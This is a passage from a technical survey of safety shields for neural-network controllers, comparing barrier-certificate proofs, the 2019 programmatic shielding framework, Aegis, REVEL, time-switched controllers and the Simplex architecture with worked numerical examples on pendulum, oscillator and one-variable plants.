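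Prajna and Jadbabaie measured how much such strictness can weaken a safety proof. In continuous time, E only needs to stop rising at the boundary, where E = 0, because a run cannot leave the invariant without crossing it. A discrete step can jump over the boundary, so the 2019 framework cannot use this weaker condition. A single convex search no longer suffices under the weaker condition, so Prajna and Jadbabaie alternate between improving the certificate and the multipliers. In one test, a controller had to keep a variable below 5 despite a disturbance of size up to 1. The strict condition proved this only for disturbances up to 0.005. The next round of the search raised the limit to 0.625, and the one after that raised it to 1.

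The weaker condition, as stated in the 2004 theorem, can accept an unsafe system. It only requires that E is not rising where E = 0. Suppose a state x moves steadily from −1, an initial state, to 1, an unsafe one, and let E = x³. E has zero slope at x = 0, so it meets the theorem's conditions. The inequality that the solver actually checks is stronger and rejects this example, so the test results still hold. *Exponential-Condition-Based Barrier Certificate Generation for Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems* (2013) offers a compromise that keeps the search convex. It lets E rise inside the invariant, but more and more slowly as E approaches zero.

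Sums of squares are another source of failure, because some polynomials that are never negative, such as x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, cannot be written that way. More complicated multipliers often help. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) relies on a theorem that guarantees a suitable sum of squares for any polynomial that is strictly positive on a bounded region of the right kind, but the required degree may be far beyond what a solver can handle. A safe system may also have no barrier certificate at all, as Lewis, Zuliani and Soudjani (2023) point out in *Verification of Quantum Systems using Barrier Certificates*.

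Even when the search succeeds, the invariant it finds can exclude safe states. For the pendulum with a limit of 23 degrees, the first of the three formulas that Zhu and colleagues found is −17.28η − 10.09ω. Its certificate has degree 4, and for a pendulum at rest the invariant covers angles from about −22.7 to 14.6 degrees. The pendulum and the formula both behave the same way on either side, so the mirror image of this invariant is also an invariant. The formula is therefore safe for a pendulum at rest at 20 degrees, even though the solver's invariant excludes that state.

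### An exact answer for linear systems

Because Aegis works with a linear model and a linear program, it can often compute the largest invariant exactly. Control theorists know it as the maximal output admissible set, the set of all states from which the controller keeps the model within its limits forever. Shi and colleagues compute it with linear programming, which finds the largest value of a linear expression over a set described by linear limits. The procedure works as follows:

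1. Start with all the states that are within the limits now.
2. For each limit, find the worst case one step later, meaning the state in the set that would come closest to the limit or exceed it by the most.
3. If no state in the set would exceed any limit, stop. The set is an invariant.
4. Otherwise, remove the states that would exceed a limit, and repeat the test one step further ahead.

For the one-variable plant with a = −2s, the set starts as the interval from −2 to 2. The worst case one step later is 1.8, which is within the interval, so the procedure stops immediately. This gives the same invariant as c = 4 without requiring a template.

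With the drifting program a = −0.999s, the worst case is 2.0002, so the procedure trims the interval slightly and checks another step ahead. It never finishes because every round trims a little more. After 6,932 rounds the interval no longer includes s = 1. That state is a real counterexample, since a run from it passes 2 at that step, whereas a failed search for a barrier certificate doesn't provide a counterexample.

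If the controller makes the model settle and the limits bound every variable, the procedure always ends. Otherwise it may run forever, in which case Aegis produces no shield. Shi and colleagues report that this never happened in their experiments.

The exactness applies only to the linear model, and Aegis uses the set only while building the shield.

### Boxes of states

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduced REVEL, which keeps a network safe during training and rebuilds the shield several times in the process. REVEL proves its programs safe by abstract interpretation, which, like the closed-loop verifiers for neural networks, passes a set of possible states through the controller and the plant step by step. It replaces the exact set with a simpler one that is guaranteed to contain it, such as a box with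 a lower and an upper bound for each variable.

Boxes are simple to compute with, but they lose information. For the one-variable plant with a = −2s, a verifier that first simplifies the closed loop to 0.9s maps the box [−1, 1] to [−0.9, 0.9], which lies inside the original box, so the proof is finished. A verifier that handles the parts separately computes that a is in [−2, 2], s + a is in [−3, 3], and the next state is in [−1.3, 1.3]. This calculation ignores that a large s always comes with a strongly negative a. The bound grows to 1.69 and then 2.197 over the next two steps, so the verifier cannot prove the program safe, even though it is.

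A verifier can also handle a box of programs at once, with a range for each coefficient. Suppose the program is a = θs, where θ can be anything from −20 to −2. The closed loop then multiplies s by something between −0.9 and 0.9, so a single calculation proves all of these programs safe. REVEL uses this to imitate the network while keeping the program safe. It finds a box of safe coefficients around the current program, adjusts the coefficients to match the network more closely, and moves them back to the nearest point of the box if they have left it. It then computes a new box and repeats.

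REVEL also treats nonlinear plants differently from Aegis, using linear upper and lower bounds that Anderson and colleagues wrote by hand for each plant. The proof therefore covers everything the nonlinear functions could do between those bounds. This approach is slow. Building shields took between 74% and 97% of the training time on eight of the ten tasks, and the slowest task needed almost eight hours for five shields.

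Their guarantee is also weaker than the definition of an invariant implies, because in the experiments it covers only a fixed number of time steps after the program takes over. The drifting program a = −0.999s would pass such a test from every initial state over any horizon shorter than 6,932 steps.

### Whether the safe region has to be convex

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The box of allowed angles and velocities for a pendulum is convex, but the safe part of a road with an obstacle in the middle is not, because a straight line from one side of the obstacle to the other passes through it. A robot that must steer around obstacles therefore needs a method that can handle non-convex safe regions.

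Shi and colleagues say that Aegis needs a convex safe region, and that the 2019 framework does too because it relies on convex optimisation. They are right about Aegis, because linear programming works on states that meet every one of a set of linear constraints, and such states always form a convex set. If the safe region isn't convex, a user could choose a convex part of it that contains all the initial states, but the proof would then treat the rest as forbidden.

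In the 2019 framework, the convexity of E does not restrict the shape of the safe region. Zhu and colleagues write that E "is convex" and explain in a footnote that this means a weighted average of two valid certificates is also a valid certificate. In the one-variable example, s² − 1 and s² − 4 are both valid, and so is their average, s² − 2.5. Convexity here is a property of the set of certificates, and it lets a solver search that set efficiently. Lewis and colleagues make the same point about the term "convex barrier certificate".

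An obstacle causes no difficulty in principle. E has to be positive on every unsafe state, and the unsafe states can form several separate pieces, so an obstacle adds one more piece, with its own polynomial inequality and its own multiplier. If the only unsafe states of the one-variable plant were those from 1.5 to 1.8, the safe states would form two separate pieces, but s² − c would still be a valid certificate for any c from 1 up to (but not including) 2.25.

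Prajna and Jadbabaie had already solved a problem of this kind in 2004, using the strict, convex version of the conditions. Their system has two variables, and the unsafe set is a disc of radius 0.4 centred at (−1, −1). The safe region, which is everything outside the disc, is not convex. They found a certificate of degree 4. Lewis and colleagues print a certificate for a version of the same example. Its value is about 7.8 at the centre of the unsafe disc and about −3.2 at the centre of the initial states. The invariant is not convex either, since it contains (0, 0) and (−2, −2) but not their midpoint, the centre of the unsafe disc.

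In one experiment in the 2019 paper, Zhu and colleagues added an obstacle to the self-driving task, and their method found a shield with a single formula. This result is hard to reconcile with a requirement that safe regions be convex, though the disc is clearer evidence because they say little about the obstacle.

Obstacles cause trouble for the program. Suppose runs of the one-variable plant could also start at 1.9, on the far side of the unsafe interval from 1.5 to 1.8. The program a = −2s takes the state from 1.9 to 1.71, which is unsafe, so no certificate can cover that start. A stronger program, a = −6s, halves the state at every step and takes it from 1.9 straight to 0.95. A discrete-time proof allows this jump because it covers the state only once per step, but a real plant would pass through the unsafe interval on the way. The proof is therefore meaningful near an obstacle only if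 the system moves a short distance per step compared with the obstacle's width.

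## Splitting the starting states when one program is not enough

When the 2019 framework cannot prove one program safe from every initial state, it finds a program that it can prove safe from some of them, then another for the remaining states, and continues until the programs together cover every initial state. The procedure adapts a general technique called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

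### Learning from counterexamples

The general technique alternates between a synthesizer, which proposes programs that work on a few example inputs, and a verifier, which checks whether they work on all inputs. For example, if the task is to return the larger of two numbers x and y, and the only example so far is x = 3, y = 1, the synthesizer may propose "return x". The verifier finds that this fails for x = 1, y = 3 and adds that input to the examples. Now neither "return x" nor "return y" fits, so the synthesizer has to propose something like "if x ≥ y return x, else return y". The verifier finds no input on which this program is wrong, so the loop ends.

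*CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes the usual verifier, a logic solver that searches for an input that violates the specification. The solver returns such an input if one exists; otherwise, the program is correct for every input.

*Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) explains that the loop is certain to find a correct program if the set of candidates is finite and contains one, because every counterexample rules out at least the current candidate. Jha and Seshia point out in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) that this guarantee does not hold when there are infinitely many candidates. The sketches in the 2019 framework have real-valued unknowns, so they allow infinitely many candidates.

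Some verifiers for controllers return useful counterexamples. In *Trainify*, Jin, Tian and colleagues divide the state space into boxes and train a network that treats all states in a box alike, so a model checker can examine the finite set of boxes. If a safety property fails, the checker returns the boxes where it fails, and the method splits them into smaller ones and resumes training.

A search for a barrier certificate either finds one or reports that the template contains none, and in the second case it supplies no failing run. Zhu and colleagues therefore use "counterexample" in a weaker sense, to mean an initial state from which they have not yet proved any program safe. A run from that state may still be safe.

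### The loop, step by step

The 2019 algorithm keeps a list of programs, each with its invariant. The list starts empty. A state is covered if it lies in at least one of these invariants.

1. Check with the solver Z3 whether the invariants cover every initial state. If they do, stop and return the list.
2. Otherwise, pick an initial state s₀ that no invariant covers.
3. Set a radius r to the diameter of the set of initial states.
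4. Form a box around s₀ that contains every initial state whose variables all lie within r of those of s₀.
5. Run the imitation search from the beginning, using simulated runs that start in this box.
6. Search for an invariant of the resulting program that contains the whole box.
7. If there is none, halve r and go back to step 4.
8. If there is one, add the program and its invariant to the list and go back to step 1.

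r starts at the full diameter, so the first attempt always covers all the initial states, and the algorithm splits them only if that attempt fails. In the one-variable plant, the initial states run from −1 to 1, so the diameter is 2. If s₀ is 0.6, the successive boxes are the intervals [−1, 1], [−0.4, 1], [0.1, 1] and [0.35, 0.85].

A smaller box of starting states makes it easier to find both a program and an invariant. The imitation search can fit the program's parameters to runs that start close together, and the invariant no longer has to contain distant corners of a larger box. The invariant also usually covers states outside the box, so a few programs can be enough to cover all the starting states.

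When the starting states are split, each new counterexample leads to an additional program, and any program that has passed its proof stays unchanged. The ordinary loop would instead revise its one program after each counterexample.

### Two programs for the Duffing oscillator

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the loop with the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring that gets stiffer as it stretches. Its state consists of a position x and a velocity y. The position changes at the rate y, and the velocity changes at the rate

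−0.6y − x − x³ + a

where a is the action. Runs start with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. A state is unsafe if either variable goes beyond 5 in either direction. The sketch is θ₁x + θ₂y, and the certificate template has degree 4.

The algorithm first picked the state (−0.46, −0.36). After reducing the box, it found the formula 0.39x − 1.41y, with an invariant that covers only part of the initial states. Z3 then returned (2.249, 2) as a state outside it. A second round of synthesis from that state produced the formula 0.88x − 2.34y, and the two invariants together covered everything. The finished program is:

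```
if E₁(x, y) ≤ 0:       return 0.39x − 1.41y
else if E₂(x, y) ≤ 0:  return 0.88x − 2.34y
else:                  abort
```

The conditions are the two barrier certificates:

E₁ = 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + 0.4xy³ + 29.6x³ + 20.1x²y + 11.3xy² + 1.6y³ + 25.2x² + 39.2xy + 53.7y² − 680

E₂ = 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619

The table gives their values at the second counterexample and at the four corners of the initial states. A value of zero or less means the invariant contains the state.

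| State (x, y) | E₁ | E₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (2.249, 2) | 1,129 | −164 |
| (2.5, 2) | 1,678 | −7 |
| (2.5, −2) | 561 | −105 |
| (−2.5, 2) | −62 | 105 |
| (−2.5, −2) | −1 | 213 |

The first invariant contains the two left corners, and the second contains the two right corners. Together they could contain all four corners and still miss states in between, so the algorithm needs a solver for step 1.

Zhu and colleagues write that neither formula is safe from all initial states by itself. For the second formula, an energy argument shows otherwise. Under that formula the velocity changes at the rate −2.94y − 0.12x − x³. Consider the quantity

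V = y²/2 + 0.06x² + x⁴/4

which plays the part of the oscillator's energy. It changes at the rate −2.94y², so it never rises. At the initial states V is at most 12.14, its value at the corners. Every unsafe state has a V of at least 12.5, since a velocity of 5 alone contributes that much. No run from any initial state can therefore become unsafe. This argument is for continuous time, but with a time step of 0.01 Euler's method adds too little energy to close the gap.

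So the second formula would have been enough, and the split reflects what the solver could prove. The algorithm could not discover this because it had found the formula for a smaller box, and it never tries to prove such a formula safe from the remaining initial states.

### Three programs for the pendulum

For the pendulum with an angle limit of 23 degrees, the loop produced three formulas. The conditions are again certificates of degree 4, with the angle η in radians and the angular velocity ω in radians per second. The table shows the angles each invariant covers when the pendulum is at rest and the corners of the initial states it contains. Each corner is written as an angle in degrees and an angular velocity in degrees per second.

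| Branch | Action | Angles covered at rest | Corners covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −17.28η − 10.09ω | −22.7° to 14.6° | (−20, −20) |
| 2 | −17.34η − 10.74ω | −21.1° to 17.4° | (−20, 20) |
| 3 | −25.79η − 16.25ω | −8.6° to 22.1° | (20, 20) and (20, −20) |

No single invariant covers the range from −20 to 20 degrees, even for a pendulum at rest. The third formula pushes about one and a half times as hard as the others. A pendulum released at 18 degrees starts under the third formula because its state is outside the other two invariants.

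The strong third formula may be unnecessary, because the first two invariants and their mirror images, which are also invariants, already contain all four corners. The algorithm does not use such symmetries, so it treats the right side as a new problem.

Eleven of the fifteen benchmarks in the 2019 experiments needed only one formula. The quadcopter needed two, the pendulum three, and the cart-pole and a platoon of four cars needed four each. A platoon of eight cars, with twice as many state variables, needed only one, so the number of branches does not simply grow with the size of the plant.

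### Why the branches are safe together

Each invariant's proof covers only one formula. The finished program can switch formulas during a run, so it needs its own proof. Zhu and colleagues check the three conditions in turn to prove that the union of the branch invariants is an invariant of the whole program.

- The union contains every initial state, because the loop stops only when Z3 has confirmed this.
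- The union contains no unsafe state, because none of the separate invariants contains one.
- The system never leaves the union. Take any state in it, and let branch i be the first branch whose invariant contains that state. The program then applies formula i. Since invariant i is an invariant of formula i, the next state is also in invariant i, and so it is in the union.

The third condition also covers runs that cross from one region into another. Suppose formula 3 is controlling a run that reaches a state also inside invariant 1. The program tests the conditions in order, so it switches to formula 1. Invariant 1 holds for every run that starts inside it, whatever happened earlier, so the run's safety no longer depends on formula 3.

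The order of the tests also limits how often the program can switch formulas. When the program applies formula i, the next state is still in invariant i, so the first matching branch at the next step is i or an earlier one. While it controls the plant, the program therefore never returns to a formula it has left, and a program with three branches switches at most twice.

The one-variable plant shows such a crossing. Suppose branch 1 uses a = −2s with the interval from −1 to 1, and branch 2 uses a = −3s with the interval from −2 to 2. From s = 1.9, branch 2 multiplies the state by 0.8 at each step, giving 1.52, 1.216 and 0.973. The last state is inside branch 1's interval, so branch 1 takes over and multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step from then on.

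The action can jump when the program switches branches. If the pendulum drifts slowly inward from 18 degrees, the program switches from branch 3 to branch 2 near 17.4 degrees, and the push drops from about 7.8 to 5.3 in one step. The proof still holds because it does not require the action to change smoothly.

As long as the plant follows its model, the program never reaches the "abort" at its end, because every state in the run lies in one of the invariants.

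### When the loop does not end

The algorithm is sound, meaning that any program it returns is safe in the model, but it may never return one. The inner loop can keep halving the box around one state forever, for example if the network is unsafe there or the sketch is too weak.

A weak sketch alone can cause this. Suppose the sketch for the one-variable plant allows only a constant action, a = θ. The closed loop is then next s = 1.1s + 0.1θ, and s stays constant only at s = −θ. For a start at 0.5, the best choice is θ = −0.5, but any distance from 0.5 grows by 10% at every step. A run from 0.501 passes the limit of 2 after 77 steps. Every box around 0.5 contains states that eventually pass the limit, so the proof fails at every radius, although a = −2s would solve the problem.

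There may also be initial states from which no program can keep the system safe, like the pendulum at 89.5 degrees that swings outward too fast to stop. The loop would then halve the radius again and again, as it does with the weak sketch. The user therefore cannot tell from the shrinking box whether to write a richer sketch or exclude some starting states. The certificate template can also be the problem, as the Duffing example suggests, and then a higher-degree template may help.

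The outer loop can also run forever if each new invariant covers only part of the remaining gap. It must end if the proof always succeeds before the radius falls below some fixed size. Suppose that size is 5 for the pendulum, whose initial states span 40 degrees and 40 degrees per second. Each invariant then covers every state within 5 degrees and 5 degrees per second of its starting state, so any two starting states the loop picks differ by more than 5 in at least one variable. The loop can pick at most 9 × 9 = 81 such states. With 16 variables, the limit is 9¹⁶, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵. These are worst cases, and no 2019 benchmark needed more than four branches.

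Kresse and colleagues guarantee that the search ends by making it finite. Their repair method, ReachECO, works on controllers with finitely many cells, each assigned one fixed action. It passes sets of states through the closed loop until some set has no provably safe next step under the current controller, then tries other actions there. If none leads to safety, as when a car is already going too fast to brake in time, it goes back one time step and looks for an earlier change that keeps the system safe for one step longer. They prove that this process ends and that any repaired controller it returns is safe for the horizon checked, but it can end without a repair, and the proof does not apply to formulas with real-valued coefficients.

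### Adjusting one formula instead

Aegis, by Shi and colleagues, also uses counterexamples, but it keeps a single formula and adjusts the coefficients, guided by the training reward, until no counterexample remains. This is closer to the ordinary loop, in which each failure leads to a revision of the same program. Because Aegis computes its safe set exactly, a run from any of its counterexamples does break a limit in the linear model.

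Coverage is also easier to check. The safe set is convex, so if it contains the corners of a box of initial states, it contains the whole box. Checking the corners is not enough for a union of invariants, which may not be convex.

Shi and colleagues call the procedure conditionally complete, meaning that if the safe set can be computed each time and the refinement converges, the final formula is safe from every initial state. Convergence is not guaranteed.

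The pendulum example suggests a possible weakness in this search. Refinement lowered both coefficients by exactly 0.01081904, as if the search shifted all coefficients by the same amount. The random search in the 2019 framework draws a separate number for each unknown, so it can move in any direction. If Aegis always shifts its coefficients together, it cannot change the difference between them. For example, it could not strengthen the pendulum formula's responses to both angle and velocity, because the two coefficients have opposite signs.

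Even so, Aegis found a single safe formula for each of its eight test systems, including versions of the four plants for which the 2019 framework needed several. This fits the evidence from the Duffing oscillator that some splits come from the proof method. The comparison is loose, though, because Aegis proves safety for a linear approximation of each plant and some of the limits differ. For example, its pendulum may lean up to 30 degrees instead of 23.

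A single formula cannot handle every plant. If two groups of initial states need opposite reactions in similar states, or an obstacle separates them, Aegis cannot add a branch.

### Cutting regions with planes

REVEL, the method of Anderson and colleagues, also builds programs with several linear formulas, but it splits to bring the shield closer to the network, which keeps changing during training. It starts with a hand-written shield that is already proved safe.

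In each round, REVEL picks one region and cuts it in two with a plane (a straight line when there are two state variables). It then fits a new formula on each side, starting from the old one and keeping the coefficients within a range it can prove safe. If the divided shield imitates the network better than the best one so far, REVEL keeps it; otherwise it discards the cut. The search ends after a fixed number of rounds, and REVEL has a safe shield available throughout.

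REVEL therefore avoids a loop that never ends, but only because the user supplies a first program that is safe from every initial state. The 2019 loop has to find such a program itself.

The planes also change what has to be proved. The 2019 program uses the invariants to choose which formula acts, and the proof for the union depends on this. REVEL uses the planes instead, so a run can cross a plane while it is still inside the old formula's invariant but outside the new one's. Neither formula's proof covers what happens next, so REVEL needs a safe region for the whole shield.

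### Switching over time

Xiong and Jagannathan choose between formulas based on elapsed time. Their program can change controllers every 100 steps, regardless of the state. Two runs that pass through the same state at different times may therefore receive different actions, whereas the 2019 program always gives the same action in a given state.

With ten controllers, there are 10⁵ schedules for 500 steps and 10¹⁰ for 1,000, so the method uses three rules to shorten the search. To test a schedule, it computes the set of states the system can reach at each step under bounded noise and checks that the set stays within the limits.

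- If a partial schedule already has more possible safety violations than the best complete one, drop every schedule that begins with it.
- If two partial schedules of the same length lead to sets of which one contains the other, drop the larger. For example, if one controller shrinks the states to between −0.3 and 0.3 after 100 steps and another only to between −0.5 and 0.5, any continuation that is safe from the wider interval is also safe from the narrower one.
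- If the set at some step lies inside an earlier set of the same schedule, and all the sets so far are safe, stop and accept the schedule for all later steps.

The last rule can turn a proof for a limited time into one without a time limit. Xiong and Jagannathan continue with whichever controller was active last, which is sound if that controller was active the whole time between the two sets and the plant's equations do not change over time. If the schedule switched controllers in between, the program would have to repeat the whole sequence, because the last controller alone may not bring the system back into the earlier set.

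In the paper's comparison, searching over schedules was much faster than splitting the states. The 2019 tool found no verified controller within an hour on 13 of 20 benchmarks, while the new method solved each of them. All the benchmarks were linear plants, and many consisted of several copies of a smaller one, so the result is weak evidence about the nonlinear plants that the polynomial certificates can handle. The two tools' guarantees also differ, since the 2019 proof always covers runs of unlimited length.

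Time-based switching suits a plant whose behaviour changes on a known schedule, such as the drone in changing wind. Splitting the state space would not help there unless the state included the time, because the right action at a given position and speed depends on the current wind.

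## When the program overrides the network

To serve as a shield, a program with a safety proof also needs a rule for when its action replaces the network's. The 2019 framework and Aegis use different rules, and only the 2019 rule comes with a proof. Both rules apply after the network has proposed an action, whereas some shields built from safety games remove unsafe actions before the network chooses.

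### Checking the predicted next state

Zhu and colleagues apply this rule at every time step:

1. Compute the network's action for the current state.
2. Use the plant model to predict the next state under that action.
3. If the predicted state lies in the invariant, apply the network's action. Otherwise, apply the program's action for the current state.

If the program has several branches, the invariant in step 3 is the union of the branch invariants.

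For the one-variable plant, the next state is s + 0.1(s + a), or 1.1s + 0.1a. Suppose the program is a = −2s and the certificate is s² − 4, so the invariant runs from −2 to 2. If the network outputs a = 5 at s = 1.5, the predicted state is 2.15, which is outside the invariant. The shield therefore applies the program's action of −3, and the state moves to 1.35. If the network instead outputs a = 0, the predicted state is 1.65, and the shield allows the action.

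With the certificate s² − 2.25, the invariant runs only from −1.5 to 1.5, and the shield also blocks a = 0. At s = 1.5, the larger invariant allows actions from −36.5 to 3.5, while the smaller one allows only actions from −31.5 to −1.5.

An intervention does not show that the network was about to cause a failure. Zhu and colleagues claim only that they have no proof of safety for the predicted state. Shi and colleagues overstate the danger when they write that entering a state outside the invariant can inevitably make the system unsafe. For example, the state 1.65 lies outside the smaller interval, but the program would bring the plant back from it.

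### Why this rule is safe

The proof shows by induction that the state is in the invariant at every time step. This guarantees safety because the invariant contains no unsafe state.

The first state lies in the invariant because the invariant contains every initial state. Now suppose the state lies in the invariant at some step. The shield applies the network's action only if the predicted next state is in the invariant, and the plant then moves to that state. If the shield applies the program's action instead, the next state is also in the invariant because the program never leads out of it. The state therefore stays in the invariant at every step.

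The argument doesn't depend on any property of the network, so it holds even if the network is badly trained or the actions are random. The shield can fail if any of the argument's three premises is false.

- The run starts inside the invariant. A pendulum that starts at 89.5 degrees and swings outward at 60 degrees per second will pass 90 degrees whatever the shield does.
- The prediction is correct. Suppose the real one-variable plant responds a little more strongly than the model, so that next s = 1.1s + 0.12a. At s = 1.5 the network proposes a = 3. The model predicts 1.95 and the shield allows the action, but the real state becomes 2.01. A disturbance can do the same unless the check leaves room for it.
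- The program's proof is valid. Suppose a faulty proof had accepted the drifting program a = −0.999s with the interval from −2 to 2. The network may move the state to exactly 2, since 2 is in the interval. If it then proposes a = 0, the shield switches to the program, which moves the state to 2.0002.

A program with three branches switches formulas at most twice when it runs alone. When it serves as a shield, the network can move the state from one branch's region to another and back, so the program may use its formulas in any order and any number of times. The proof still holds because it covers each step separately.

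### Comparing the network's action with the program's

Aegis computes the program's action and overrides the network if the two actions differ by more than a threshold λ. It doesn't make predictions or check an invariant at runtime. For the quadcopter, the program is −0.48η − 1.29ω and the threshold is 0.59. At a tilt of η = 0.5 with no rotation (ω = 0), the program's action is −0.24, so the shield allows any action from −0.83 to 0.35. The threshold for the pendulum is about 0.22.

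The idea is that an action close to a safe one should also be safe. However, small differences can add up if they always point the same way. Suppose that on the one-variable plant the network's action always exceeds the program's by exactly λ, so a = −2s + λ and the shield never intervenes. The closed loop is then

next s = 0.9s + 0.1λ

The state moves a tenth of the way toward λ at every step. The table shows a run that starts at s = 1.

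| Threshold λ | The state approaches | First step beyond 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | never |
| 2 | 2 | never |
| 2.1 | 2.1 | 23 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 11 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |

Any threshold up to 2 is provably safe on this plant. If s is between −2 and 2 and the network's action differs from the program's by at most 2, the next state is at most 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2 in size. This holds for every network, including one whose differences change sign. A threshold of 2.5 is unsafe because the shield would allow a constant difference of 2.5, which pushes the state past the limit.

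The threshold rule and the invariant rule block different harmless actions. At s = 1.5, a threshold of 2 allows actions from −5 to −1, so it blocks a = 0, which the invariant from −2 to 2 would allow. At s = 1, the same threshold allows a = 0, which leads to 1.1, but a 2019 shield with the invariant from −1 to 1 would block it. Aegis can therefore be more permissive than a 2019 shield whose solver returned a small invariant, but it is not more permissive in general.

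### How Aegis chooses the threshold

Shi and colleagues choose λ by trial in simulation. For each candidate threshold, they run the network with the shield and count three things: the safety violations V, the interventions I, and the necessary interventions N, which are those that prevented a violation. The best threshold is the one with the lowest value of

log(V + 1) − N / (I + 1)

The first term penalises violations, and the second rewards a shield whose interventions are mostly necessary.

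Each evaluation requires many simulated runs, so Shi and colleagues use Bayesian optimization, a method for minimizing functions that are slow to compute. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far to predict the score of any untried threshold and the uncertainty of that prediction. It then tests the threshold with the largest expected improvement over the best score, updates the model and repeats for a fixed number of rounds.

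The lowest score does not always go to the safest threshold. If the logarithm is natural, a threshold with no violations and 400 interventions, 30 of them necessary, scores −0.07. A threshold with one violation and 20 interventions, all necessary, scores −0.26 and is therefore preferred. This can happen only with a single violation, because two or more always give a positive score, while a threshold with no violations scores zero or less.

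Simulated runs can also miss slow failures. Suppose the network for the one-variable plant has learned the drifting policy a = −0.999s and the tuning runs last 5,000 steps. The state never passes 1.65 in such a run, so no threshold produces any violations or necessary interventions. Every threshold therefore scores zero, and the scores give no basis for choosing a threshold of 2 over one of 100. With a threshold of 100, the shield never intervenes in the safe range, and a run from s = 1 becomes unsafe at step 6,932.

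### Whether the threshold has a proof

Shi and colleagues do not prove their thresholds safe, and they acknowledge that a badly chosen threshold can leave the system unsafe. Their proof covers the linear program only when it alone controls the plant, starting from an initial state. In the shielded system, the network acts most of the time and may take the plant to states that the program would never have reached.

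The evidence for the chosen thresholds comes from tests. On each of the eight systems, none of 1,000 random shielded runs of 5,000 steps entered an unsafe state. This gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such runs would fail. The tests are good evidence of safety for those networks and starting states, but they do not support the paper's statement that the systems stay safe "at all times".

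Shi and colleagues also tested shields with randomly chosen thresholds instead of tuned ones. Averaged over the eight systems, 117 of 1,000 runs were unsafe, compared with 79 with no shield. They explain that a random threshold can be too strict, which causes needless interventions, or too loose, which lets unsafe actions through. Neither effect explains why a shield would do worse than none, because a very strict shield is almost the same as the safe program and a very loose one is almost the same as the bare network. A more likely explanation is that switching between two controllers can cause failures that neither causes alone. The program may take over in a state outside its proven region, and may then return control to the network in a state that was rare in its training.

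Aegis could have a proof with little extra work. While building the shield, it already computes the program's largest invariant in the linear model, and a few linear inequalities describe this invariant. If the shield also predicted the next state and checked it against these inequalities, the induction proof of the 2019 rule would apply, though only for the linear model. Aegis could instead calculate the largest safe threshold in advance, as the one-variable example does, by treating the difference between the two actions as a bounded disturbance. This threshold may be much smaller than a tuned one, because it has to allow for the worst possible network.

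### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers were using trusted controllers to back up untrusted ones before anyone shielded a neural network. Their design, called the Simplex architecture, has an advanced controller that performs well but lacks a safety proof, a baseline controller that has one, and a decision module that switches between them. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the advanced controller can be a human pilot. In Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, the baseline controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up.

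*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rover whose baseline controller brakes as hard as it can. At speed v and maximum deceleration d, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2d) to stop. The baseline controller can prevent a collision if it takes over while this distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. The states where this holds form its recoverable region. For example, a rover that travels at 10 metres per second and can slow by 5 metres per second every second needs 10 metres to stop. If an obstacle is 11.5 metres away and the time step is 0.1 seconds, the rover can continue at the same speed for one more step, which leaves 10.5 metres, but not for a second, which would leave 9.5.

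The recoverable region serves as the invariant, and Phan and colleagues list three ways to decide when to switch. The first is to simulate the plant for one step and check whether it leaves the region, as in the 2019 rule. The second is to compute all the states the plant could reach in one step, which helps when its behaviour is uncertain. The third checks only the current state, not the proposed action. The designer shrinks the region by the largest distance the state can move in one step, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) also describes, and the baseline controller takes over whenever the state is outside the smaller region. On the one-variable plant with actions between −5 and 5, the state can move by at most 0.7 per step, so the region from −2 to 2 shrinks to −1.3 to 1.3. At s = 1.5, the baseline controller takes over even if the network proposes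 a harmless action.

The traditional Simplex design differs from a shield mainly in how long an override lasts. Its baseline controller keeps control permanently after it takes over, while the 2019 shield decides again at every step. Suppose the network for the one-variable plant always proposes a = 5 and the invariant runs from −2 to 2. The shield then lets the network act about once every five steps, and the state keeps moving back and forth between roughly 1.2 and 2. The action can jump from 5 to about −4 in a single step, which would strain a real motor. In the traditional design, the program takes over once and brings the state toward zero, but the network never acts again.

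Phan and colleagues propose a compromise in which the decision module simulates the network for a number of steps and returns control to it only if no new override would follow in that time. With a horizon of ten steps, the network that always proposes 5 would not regain control, since it would leave the invariant within ten steps from any state in it. Meanwhile, an algorithm retrains the network, so it may regain control later. The condition for switching back does not affect safety, because each proposed action is still checked. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also returns control once the system is safe and stable.

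Zhu and colleagues saw repeated overrides on the platoon of eight cars. After the program corrected one action, the network proposed another unsafe one at the next step, and the program had to correct several in a row before the platoon reached states the network could handle.

Designers still use the Simplex pattern for learned controllers. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses a verified controller as a backup for a learned one and stresses that the two need not have the same abilities. The 2019 framework has the same premise.

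### Model predictive shielding

A shield can also postpone part of the proof until the system is running. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) starts with a backup policy and a set of states from which that policy provably stays safe forever. The set can be small. At every time step, the shield predicts the next state under the network's action and simulates the backup policy from there. If the simulated run reaches the set within a fixed number of steps without violating the safety limits, the shield applies the network's action. Otherwise it applies the backup policy's action.

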